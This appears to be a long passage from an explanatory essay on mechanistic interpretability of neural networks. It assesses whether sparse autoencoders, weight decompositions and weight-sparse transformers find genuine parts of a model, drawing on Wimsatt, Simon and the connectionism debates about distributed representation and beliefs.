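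The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so training can move each direction much closer to a meaningful one. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the greatest possible similarity with such a target to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the detection score to 0.637.

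Good benchmark scores do not prove that a dictionary has found the network's own directions. The frozen decoder is the most relevant case for additivity. It explains 57 per cent of the variance when its random directions are drawn to match the overall spread of the activations, and 43 per cent when they are drawn uniformly. Almost any large set of directions can therefore give a rough additive description, and only the improvement to 85 per cent depends on learning better directions.

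### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data in 100 dimensions by adding about 20 random directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent.

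When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs recovered less than 10 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

This is a hard test because, with 20 active features and typical overlaps of 1/√100 = 0.1, interference is about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 of a feature's own reading, four times as much as in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions. But TopK's success when the features were equally common shows that the vectors contained enough information to recover them. The other designs found a different additive description of data that were additive by construction. An autoencoder can therefore correctly describe the data as sums but misidentify the features being summed.

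Recovery is easier in less crowded data. Heap and colleagues found that standard autoencoders recovered the features of a toy dataset almost perfectly, provided the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty lay within a narrow range. With real activations, the true features are unknown, so researchers can't choose the penalty by checking which value recovers them. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where partly frozen TopK dictionaries again came close to a fully trained one.

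### Practical tasks

If dictionaries found the parts a network uses, one might expect them to help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether dictionary features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the raw activation vectors, did better. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

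Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tried tasks that seemed to suit dictionaries, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple baselines again achieved similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

These results count against the usefulness of current dictionaries more than against additivity. A probe learns from labelled examples and can use the whole activation vector, including the part a dictionary leaves out, so it could outperform a dictionary even if every dictionary feature were genuine. It also succeeds only if the relevant information is available along some direction, as the linear picture predicts.

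### Computation without features

All these tests check whether a dictionary has found the right directions, on the assumption that a network's features are directions. The weak form of this assumption is that networks represent many variables as directions, and probes and interventions provide good evidence for it. The strong form, sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, is that networks represent everything they compute with as directions, usually as features that a person could understand one at a time. A long enough list of features would then describe the whole computation. Finding more directions does little to support the strong form, because a method that looks only for directions would miss anything else.

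A system can also behave as if it knew something without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because it has searched many continuations, even if no variable inside it represents the reasons for the choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible, not how much of it language models have.

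Even an explicit variable may be hard to recognise. For example, a network that repeats an operation several times might keep a count along some direction. An investigator who looked only at the texts that activate this direction would probably see no pattern, even though the computation depended on the count.

### The arrangement of directions

Superposition explains why feature directions overlap, but not why particular features are neighbours. If Monday and Thursday swapped places on the circle of weekdays, the overlaps between days would still be the same set of numbers, so the average interference would not change if all days were equally common and never occurred together. But the days would be out of order, and a model that counts forward around the circle would give wrong answers.

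The theory could include correlations between features, since these affected the arrangement in the toy models. But a complete table of overlaps already fixes the arrangement up to a rotation, so a theory that starts from such a table describes the geometry without explaining it.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks represent how features combine as well as which features are present. "Surprise" together with "birthday" suggests joy, for example, while "surprise" together with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. To test this idea, Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on one layer of OpenLLaMA 3B, then trained a second model to predict the dictionary's reconstruction error from its features. The second model has a linear part and a part for pairs, which uses the identity

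½[(a + b)² − a² − b²] = ab.

If a and b are the contributions of two features, this term is zero unless both are active.

The second model reduced the error by about 23 per cent, but 95.5 per cent of the improvement came from its linear part. Claflin accepts that a much larger ordinary dictionary might learn some of this. Training everything together reduced the error by 41 per cent compared with an ordinary autoencoder. It also reduced the divergence between the language model's predictions and its original ones by 51.9 per cent. The linear part alone reduced it by 50.9 per cent and the pair part alone by 8.6 per cent, so adding the pairs to the linear part gained only one percentage point.

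Claflin also changed the strength of one feature derived from the pair terms and found a non-additive effect on the scores of formal and emotional words (p = 0.027). Since Claflin had picked this feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to formality and emotion, the result is only weak evidence that such features are common. The experiments better support the claim that the dictionary had missed some linear structure than the claim that networks have a separate code for combinations.

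### When only one sparse description fits

Identifiability results state when data determine a unique description. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k active features, gave the same activation vector. Subtracting one list from the other would leave at most 2k nonzero entries, whose directions would have to cancel exactly. If no 2k directions in the dictionary can cancel in this way, at most one of the lists can exist. It is enough that

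k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign.

For the triangle, μ = 0.5 and k must be below 1.5, so the description is unique when one feature is active. The earlier alternative description, (0.3, 1.1, 0.3), is consistent with this because it uses three features. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the condition covers at most 32 active features even if no overlap exceeds 1/64, and the earlier example had 50. A description can still be unique beyond this limit, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

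This argument assumes we already know the directions. Related theorems show that the data can also determine them, apart from order and scale, if there are enough varied examples and each example is a sufficiently sparse sum of directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that finding the right dictionary can still be computationally intractable, and that under weaker assumptions there may be no unique answer.

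The identifiability theorems therefore rule out the possibility that many additive descriptions fit equally well, but only where their assumptions hold. Dictionaries trained from different random starts differ in many of their features, so either language models violate the assumptions or training fails to find the best solution. The theorems also can't support the strong feature hypothesis, because they assume that the data are sparse sums.

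### Causal tests with other coordinates

Ma and colleagues' comparison with rotated coordinates better answers the objection that the method imposes additivity. The decoder's guarantee covers the rotated parts as well as the dictionary features, so it can't explain why the features' effects on the output were more additive than those of the rotated parts. A stricter test would repeat the measurement with Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries. If their features' effects were equally additive, the advantage over rotations would not depend on learning the right directions.

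In the same experiments, an additive formula explained most of the variation in behaviour, so interactions among the tested features could account for little of it, at least outside the early layers. The experiments can't rule out computation without features, because they vary only the contributions of dictionary features.

They also don't explain why features have the neighbours they do. The interventions on the circles of days and months are more informative on this question, because they test whether the model calculates with the arrangement itself. But researchers have to suspect that such a structure exists before they can test it.

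## Do other parts, or other ways of training, come closer?

A sparse autoencoder splits up the activation vectors a network produces, but not the weights that produce them. Some researchers have tried splitting the weights instead. Others have changed how they train networks, hoping that the neurons themselves will become better parts.

### Splitting a weight matrix

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and searches for components, each a list of the same length, that add up to it. The network should need few components on any one input, and each component should be simple.

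The three-feature code in two neurons shows why all three requirements are necessary. Its weights form the matrix

W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0.87, −0.87],

where the semicolon separates the row for neuron 1 from the row for neuron 2. One way to split it is by feature:

W = [1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0] + [0, −0.5, 0; 0, 0.87, 0] + [0, 0, −0.5; 0, 0, −0.87].

Another is by neuron:

W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0, 0] + [0, 0, 0; 0, 0.87, −0.87].

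Both sums give back the original weights. But if an input contains only feature 2, the network needs one component of the split by feature and both components of the split by neuron, so the second requirement favours the split by feature. That requirement doesn't rule out leaving W whole, since a single component is then enough for every input. Simplicity does, because W has rank two, while each component of the split by feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so it has rank one.

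To train the components, Braun and colleagues estimate how much each one matters to the output on a given input, keep only the few that matter most, and adjust those until their sum reproduces the network's output. In the toy model of superposition, this recovered one component per feature, as in the split above. It also worked, with a small error, in a toy network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and in another that spreads such functions over several layers.

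The method takes a lot of memory and computation because every component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced both by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full component has about 2.4 million numbers, but a subcomponent needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the newer method can still describe superposition.

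### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

One way to test whether a network needs only a set N of its components on some input is to remove all the others at once and check that the output stays the same. This misses components that cancel each other. In the earlier test of the three-feature code, removing both neurons left an absent feature's reading at 0, but removing only neuron 2 raised it to 0.25. A test that removed both neurons and checked only that reading would wrongly class them as unneeded.

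Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project led by researchers at the company Goodfire, set a stricter requirement. If f(S) is the output when the network keeps only the components in S, then

f(N ∪ U) = f(N)

for every set U of unneeded components. It follows that for any two unneeded components i and j,

f(N ∪ {i, j}) − f(N ∪ {i}) − f(N ∪ {j}) + f(N) = 0.

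The left-hand side is the quantity Δ that measured interactions between dictionary features, so the rule is close to a direct test of Wimsatt's fourth condition. It requires unneeded components to have no effect, separately or together.

The strict rule also allows explanations to be combined, which is a form of reaggregation. If the network needs the set N₁ on one input and N₂ on another, keeping both sets should give the right output on both inputs. Without the rule, one could invent a separate component for every training input, like the dictionary with one feature for every activation vector, and add a remainder so that everything sums to the original weights. The rule excludes this because components made for other inputs disturb the output when they are left in.

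The split by feature passes. The toy model reuses the same weights for its readouts, so with all three components and only feature 1 active, the readouts are (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). Removing component 2 changes the readouts to (1, 0, −0.5), but the output is still (1, 0, 0). Removing component 3, or both, doesn't change the output either.

But a split can pass the test even when the components that the network needs interfere with each other. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), with or without component 3. Removing component 2 changes the output to (1, 0, 0), which doubles the reading of feature 1.

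### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method, called adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It is the largest model for which they have split nearly all the weight matrices, leaving out the two that convert tokens to vectors and back. The split has 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which are in regular use. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token position.

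Nobody can test every combination of thousands of unneeded subcomponents, so the training multiplies each one by a number between 0 and 1, chosen either at random or by an adversarial search for the most damaging combination. The table shows how well the model predicts text under milder treatments. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Treatment of unneeded subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
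|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Keep them all | 2.72 | 82% |
| Weaken each by a random amount | 2.84 | 27% |
| Remove them all | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary does much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. The right combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can therefore severely degrade the model's predictions.

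Some of this may be unavoidable. In a network with superposition, many unused parts leak slightly into the output, and an adversary can choose those whose leaks have the same sign, much as an adversarial example does with features. Bushnaq and colleagues think that requiring complete robustness would exclude some good decompositions, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it only for the removals that investigators would realistically make. This is a sensible practical standard, but the result then depends on what the investigators plan to do.

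The method does better than dictionaries when its size is changed. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each time the model used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from above). In the transcoders they tested, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. A steady count is good evidence against splitting, but doesn't by itself show that each run found the same subcomponents.

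Subcomponents can be polysemantic too. In some decompositions, individual subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the activation vector pointed along the direction they read and another when it pointed the opposite way. Each subcomponent is limited to a rank-one matrix, but the sum of two rank-one matrices can also be rank-one, so the limit doesn't always prevent two computations from merging into one subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently needed subcomponents to discourage such mergers.

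The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. They also gave better predictions for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objectives.

### Interactions among the needed subcomponents

After the tokens "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two subcomponents that support this prediction. Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate losses add up to 0.693, which is more than the original probability. Measured in odds, however, the separate removals divide the original odds by about 6.4 and 3.8. If these effects multiplied, removing both would divide the odds by about 24, and the actual factor is 25.

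The two subcomponents hardly interact on the log-odds scale. But this result comes from a single prompt, and both subcomponents are in the last two of the four layers, where little computation remains.

No change of scale helps with attention, the part of a language model that moves information between token positions. Attention compares a query from one position with a key from another, so its scores come from pairs of subcomponents. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is". If the pair contributes 1 to an attention score, removing either subcomponent or both lowers the score by 1, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. This interaction arises because attention multiplies queries by keys, so a better decomposition of the same weights wouldn't necessarily remove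 it.

Small circuits can hide interactions too. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raise this to 0.895, and they still predict "her" if "lady" replaces "princess". But when an adversary sets the strengths of the remaining subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents keeps it at 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but they leave out parts that suppress competing predictions.

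Bushnaq and colleagues also roughly estimated how often two subcomponents push the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs overlapped little, but a few subcomponents overlapped with nearly all the others, and overlaps were especially common in one layer. The estimate doesn't measure effects on the output, so it is only weak evidence that most subcomponents work independently.

### Larger models

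VPD relies on a second network to predict which subcomponents the model needs at each position. The second network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model being explained. A network this powerful might do some of the sorting that we would like to attribute to the model.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached larger models by splitting only one matrix at a time. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder alongside the weight components and uses each dictionary feature to switch one component on or off. The components are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so training doesn't need a signal from the end of the model.

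For one matrix in Gemma 2 2B, a language model judge had to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same component. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the new method's components and 20 per cent with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. The comparison may be unfair to VPD, since its designers meant it to decompose a whole model at once. Cao and colleagues also decomposed one matrix in Qwen 3 8B, a model more than 100 times as large as Goodfire's.

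They achieved this partly by leaving out VPD's losses on parameters and on removals, which had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their components may be easier to interpret, but nothing in the training makes the unneeded ones removable in any combination, which is the requirement that matters most here.

### Sparse activations

Efforts to train more interpretable networks began with activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, cite the softmax linear units of 2022 as an early example. These replace each value xᵢ in a layer with

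xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ).

In a layer of two units, the values 4 and 1 become 3.81 and 0.05, while 4 and 4 become 2 and 2. Large values suppress small ones, so fewer units are strongly active at once. But by construction, each unit's output now depends on all the others in its layer. The units aren't neurons in the strict sense, because the nonlinearity no longer acts on each coordinate separately.

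Sparse activity doesn't prevent polysemanticity, as Bricken and colleagues' 2023 example of one neuron and four features showed. The incentive to combine features grows with their number. Suppose n equally common features never occur together, each determines the next token, and one on-off neuron responds to k of them. The lowest possible loss is

(k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k).

With eight features, the remaining uncertainty about the next token is 1.70 nats if the neuron responds to one feature and 1.39 if it responds to four. The best neuron always responds to half of the features, because that reduces the uncertainty most. Limiting how many neurons are active doesn't remove this incentive, but having enough neurons for all the features would.

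### Sparse weights

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, limited the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, so this training discourages it.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the model severely harmed performance on its task.

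The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons or other single coordinates) and 9 connections. One early node is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first node to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The second node resembles the antipodal pairs of the toy model, since two features that never occur together share one coordinate with opposite signs.

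Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Over 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2, and a simple list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average also falls to 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

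Successful predictions like this are stronger evidence than a plausible description of a circuit. But the neurons are not all monosemantic. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in the wider training data. In more complex tasks, concepts are spread across several nodes that also have other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

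A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

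They therefore also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps to translate activations between the two. In one experiment, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and set one coordinate of the sparse model to roughly the value it has when the string opens with a single mark. After translation, this change made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to another coordinate, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

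### How the alternatives meet the four conditions

The quotation-mark experiment is close to the exchange test for neurons, but it measures the output rather than the represented features. The table compares the evidence for the two approaches, using VPD for the weight split.

| Condition | Weight subcomponents | Units of weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Intersubstitution | untested by exchanges between separate decompositions | partly measured, by changing single coordinates in two tasks |
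| Size scaling | measured: the number in use stays steady as more become available | measured only across separately trained models, where width improves both predictions and circuits |
| Reaggregation | the weights sum to the original by construction; combined explanations are trained for, but fail against a strong adversary | untested |
| No interaction | trained for among unneeded parts, but only roughly met; needed parts interact in attention | untested, since circuit tests remove everything outside the circuit together |

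Gao and colleagues test circuits in the weaker way that the Goodfire method replaced. They fix every node outside the circuit at its average, which could hide nodes that cancel each other. The nodes within a circuit might also interact heavily. This would be easy to check in the string-closing circuit, because its 12 nodes have only 4,096 subsets. One could remove each subset and calculate exactly how far the nodes' effects on the output scores are from being additive.

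## Can a network be explained by its parts if they do not simply add up?

Even if that test showed that the 12 nodes interact heavily, the circuit would still explain how the model closes a string, because the explanation already depends on how the nodes are connected. For example, the node that helps find the opening quotation mark would be useless without the node that gives the mark's type.

### Organisation and explanation

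Wimsatt reaches the same conclusion for systems in general. He calls an explanation reductive if it shows how a property of the system results from the properties and interactions of the parts. So a property that is emergent in his sense can still have a reductive explanation.

His example is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed circuit with a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates by itself. Removing the capacitor stops the oscillation rather than just changing its frequency, so size scaling fails. Engineers can still calculate the circuit's frequency and amplitude from the properties of the parts and how they are connected.

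Philosophers of science call this kind of explanation mechanistic. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies it to neural networks in three steps. Investigators divide the system into parts and operations (decomposition), work out which part performs which operation (localisation), and may then build a model from what they have learned (recomposition). Recomposition is less demanding than Wimsatt's reaggregation because investigators may put each part back in its proper place instead of regrouping the parts at will. Rabiza's examples include work at OpenAI by Cammarata and colleagues, who set out to reverse-engineer InceptionV1's curve-detecting circuit and implement the algorithm they inferred in a new network. If a rebuilt circuit detects curves, the explanation has probably captured the important organisation, whether or not the neurons contribute independently.

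A system is harder to explain when its parts interact. Wimsatt reproduces the geneticist Richard Lewontin's calculation of how many equations one needs to predict how one gene among several evolves. For ten genes with two variants each, one equation is enough if mating is random, the variants of different genes are statistically independent, and the genes' effects on fitness add up. Without these assumptions, one needs 524,799 equations.

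### Aggregate, composed and evolved systems

Levins classifies systems by how much one can learn from their parts. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts' properties, such as a mean. The parts may interact physically, as long as this does not affect the property in question. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the connections matter, but one can specify each part completely by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together, and it may be hard to identify the relevant subsystems.

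If the parts are neurons, a network is a composed system. A neuron's weights and nonlinearity determine its output for every possible input, and the other neurons affect only the signal it receives. But the weights and nonlinearity don't determine what that output represents. In the three-feature code, a value of 0.5 in neuron 1 could mean that feature 1 is present at half strength or that features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, and only neuron 2's value can distinguish these cases.

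If the parts are dictionary features, the reconstructed activation vector is an aggregate, because the decoder adds the features' contributions. The model's output is not an aggregate, and it isn't quite a composed system either, because a feature's effect on the output usually varies from prompt to prompt, so one can't specify that effect by studying the feature alone.

A trained network also has much in common with an evolved system. Training adjusts all the weights together, and researchers still disagree about whether the relevant parts are neurons, dictionary features or pieces of the weights. Wimsatt describes evolved systems by combining several partial descriptions, each of which divides the system into different parts. Interpretability researchers already do something similar when they use a dictionary to describe what a layer represents and a split of the weights to describe how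 the layer computes it.

Near-additive behaviour can be a product of organisation. Wimsatt points out that genes often seem to contribute additively to a trait only because the rest of the organism is in place. For example, a gene can add a fixed amount of pigment to the eyes only if the organism has eyes. Likewise, a computer that adds numbers correctly is not a mere aggregate of its components. In the toy models of superposition, training made the features nearly independent, with the ReLU and the biases filtering out interference. The additive formula for 16 features in a language model also held only while the rest of the model ran normally. Such results therefore do not show that the model is nothing more than a collection of features.

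### Near-decomposability

Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system also allows for organisation. As Schierwagen (2018) summarises it in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, each component behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Interactions within a component may be strong, as long as those between components are weak.

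Near-decomposability concerns how the components behave, while near-aggregativity concerns how they contribute to one property of the whole. A system can have either without the other. The two locks of a safe work independently, so the safe is nearly decomposable, but the door opens only when both are unlocked. The molecules of a gas collide constantly, so their behaviour is far from independent, but the mass of the gas is the sum of their masses.

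Simon's time scales have no obvious counterpart in a network that runs each layer once per token, but his contrast between strong and weak interactions is easier to apply. By that standard, the Goodfire researchers' weight subcomponents look roughly like a nearly decomposable system, except for the few that overlap with almost all the others.

According to Schierwagen, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, like Simon and Wimsatt, treat decomposability as a matter of degree. Systems range from aggregate to integrated, and in an integrated system the state of almost any part affects almost every other. Decomposition fails for integrated systems because a part studied in isolation no longer behaves as it did in the whole. Localisation can fail even in less integrated systems, when one function is spread over many parts or one part serves several functions, as a polysemantic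 neuron does. Schierwagen reports that Bechtel and Richardson therefore treat localisation as a hypothesis to guide research, though he thinks most cognitive scientists rely on it much more heavily.

### The argument from superposition to the absence of beliefs

Around 1990, philosophers debated a similar problem about neural networks, which they called connectionist models. Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, defines distribution as superposition, in which one point in the space of representations stands for many contents at once. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he wrote in 1991 that this definition excludes very many kinds of representation but includes virtually all the standard examples of distribution, from brains to optics.

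Superposition in this sense doesn't require more features than dimensions. Two features at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons would presumably qualify, because both neurons represent both features, even though a rotation separates them exactly. The definition can also cover weights. *Distributed vs. local representation* notes that a network normally uses the same weights to store many associations between inputs and outputs. In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), Andy Clark argued that superposition makes distributed networks distinctive, and that breaking concepts down into smaller features does not, because conventional symbolic programs can do that too.

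In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a radical conclusion from networks of this kind. They start from the claim that common sense treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that help produce other mental states and behaviour. They call this claim propositional modularity, and Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* discusses it under that name. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining and that her bicycle has a flat tyre. Either belief could make her take the bus, but common sense allows that only one of them did.

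The other premise is that some connectionist models of memory contain no such states, because every weight helps to store many propositions and no part of the network stores just one. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like these models, people don't have beliefs as common sense conceives of them. They did not claim to have shown that human memory does work this way.

Bogdan (2015) rejects the premise about common sense. He sees everyday talk of beliefs as a social practice for using and sharing information about other people, not as an early scientific theory of the mind. Such talk therefore implies no particular mental architecture that connectionism could refute. Other critics doubted that the lack of easily identifiable symbols in a network could support such a strong conclusion, and thought that connectionist models could supplement explanations in terms of beliefs.

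### What learned dictionaries change

Investigators can sometimes use learned dictionaries to separate contents that share the same neurons. The feature for Arabic script, for example, is spread over many neurons, yet it is semantically interpretable and has a fairly specific causal role. Superposition alone therefore does not rule out functionally discrete states in a network, and failing to find them by inspecting single neurons is weak evidence that they do not exist.

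The answer is only partial, because a feature for Arabic script is more like a concept than a belief. To represent the belief that Austin is the capital of Texas, a network has to connect features for Texas, capitals and Austin in the right way. The 1990 argument was also about how a network stores propositions in its weights, while a dictionary describes the activations on one input. Decomposing the weights addresses storage more directly, but researchers would still have to show that they could remove one fact without disturbing related ones, and that separate decompositions find the same part for that fact.

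Interactions between features don't support the argument against beliefs, because we ordinarily take beliefs to interact too. Believing that it is raining makes someone take an umbrella only in combination with other beliefs and desires, such as a wish to stay dry. The more serious problem is that dictionaries trained from different random starts contain different features, so it is unclear which discrete states the network has.

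### One decomposition, several or none

Some researchers expect this disagreement to disappear as methods improve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* quotes one survey that describes the aim as finding "the true, disentangled features", and another that refers to carving networks "at their joints". On this view, feature splitting is a defect, because a correct method would have one right level of detail.

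The paper argues instead for explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes may require different decompositions. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. A neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in one explanation and explain it by the opening of ion channels in another. Similarly, one decomposition of a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for understanding how it generalises. Researchers should therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

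Pluralism explains harmless splitting well, because a coarse and a fine set of features can both be useful. It explains absorption much less well, because an S feature that misses "short" serves no obvious purpose. A difference of purpose also cannot explain why retraining a dictionary from a different random start produces many different features. A pluralist can still call absorption and this instability failures because the dictionaries predict badly or are unreliable, without claiming that they miss the one true list of features.

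Wimsatt's position is close to pluralism, but he also explains why one decomposition can come to seem uniquely real. After investigators choose the parts that look most aggregative, they may go from claiming that the decomposition is very useful to claiming that its parts are all that matters. He calls this a functional localisation fallacy. He expects such claims to be strongest early in a research programme, before anyone has studied how the parts interact, and gives the human genome project as an example.

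A third position is that the search for parts is misguided. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) criticise mechanistic interpretability as reductionist. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* replies that a mechanistic approach need not treat lower levels as more important or more real than higher ones. This answers the charge of reductionism, but it doesn't show that anyone can find useful parts in a large model.

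Schierwagen argues more generally against reverse engineering the brain. He claims that cognitive systems are strongly nonlinear, so researchers should stop assuming that they can understand them by taking them apart. But nonlinearity alone does not make decomposition useless. Haemoglobin takes up oxygen nonlinearly, and chemists explain this partly by the interactions between its subunits. Networks are also easier to study than brains, since researchers know every weight and can rerun the same input with any combination of parts removed. Schierwagen's objection would be stronger if the effects of removing parts were unpredictable, but outside the early layers an additive formula usually predicted them well.

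### Preserving decisions near the boundary

Two papers from 2026 propose formal criteria for a good decomposition, and neither requires the parts to contribute additively. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, consider classifiers. They concentrate on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change would make the classifier choose a different class, because two models with similar accuracy can still disagree there. A set of components meets their criterion if

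Pr(the components and the original disagree, given an input near a boundary) ≤ ε,

and if the components are distinct and smaller than the original. To measure distinctness, they divide the number of units two components share by the number that at least one of them uses. This overlap must not exceed γ, and each component must leave out at least a share η of the original units.

Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3 in their experiments. They made one component for each class by learning which units to keep, without changing the weights, and took the class with the highest score as the joint answer. To approximate the boundary region, they used the fifth of inputs on which the original model's top two scores were closest. The table shows results for BERT-small, a language model, on two text classification tasks. Wanda is an existing method for removing less important weights.

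| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, 14 classes, learned selection | 0.052 | 0.363 | yes |
| AG News, 4 classes, learned selection | 0.213 | 0.395 | no |
| DBPedia, Wanda, single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | no |
| DBPedia, Wanda, whole units | 0.380 | 0.989 | no |

Two image classifiers also failed in every configuration. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely allow such decompositions and vision models do not. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one success in two language tasks.

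The successful result also shows only that half of the units are enough for each class, not that the classes use separate units. Each component kept half of the units. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all units and together use three quarters, an overlap of one third. The largest overlap, 0.363, is close to this.

This criterion is in some ways easier to meet than Wimsatt's conditions. If the parts are the class components and the property is the joint answer, rearranging and regrouping the parts cannot change the answer, because the highest score wins in whatever order the scores are compared. But the components interact. If classes A, B and C score 5, 4 and 1, removing B alone changes nothing, while removing B after A changes the answer from B to C. The criterion permits this because it tests only whether the intact set of components makes the same decisions as the original.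 However, it also requires the components to be distinct, which Wimsatt's conditions assume.

### Choosing the shortest faithful explanation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build organisation into their criterion. They describe a model by a diagram of its components and connections, together with the function that each component computes. An explanation of the components must agree with an explanation of what they do, and must be detailed enough to reconstruct each component's function within a chosen tolerance. Among the explanations that meet these requirements, they prefer the shortest. The length, in bits, is

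L = L(wiring) + Σ L(component) + L(interpretation),

where the last term is the cost of putting the components' functions into terms a person understands.

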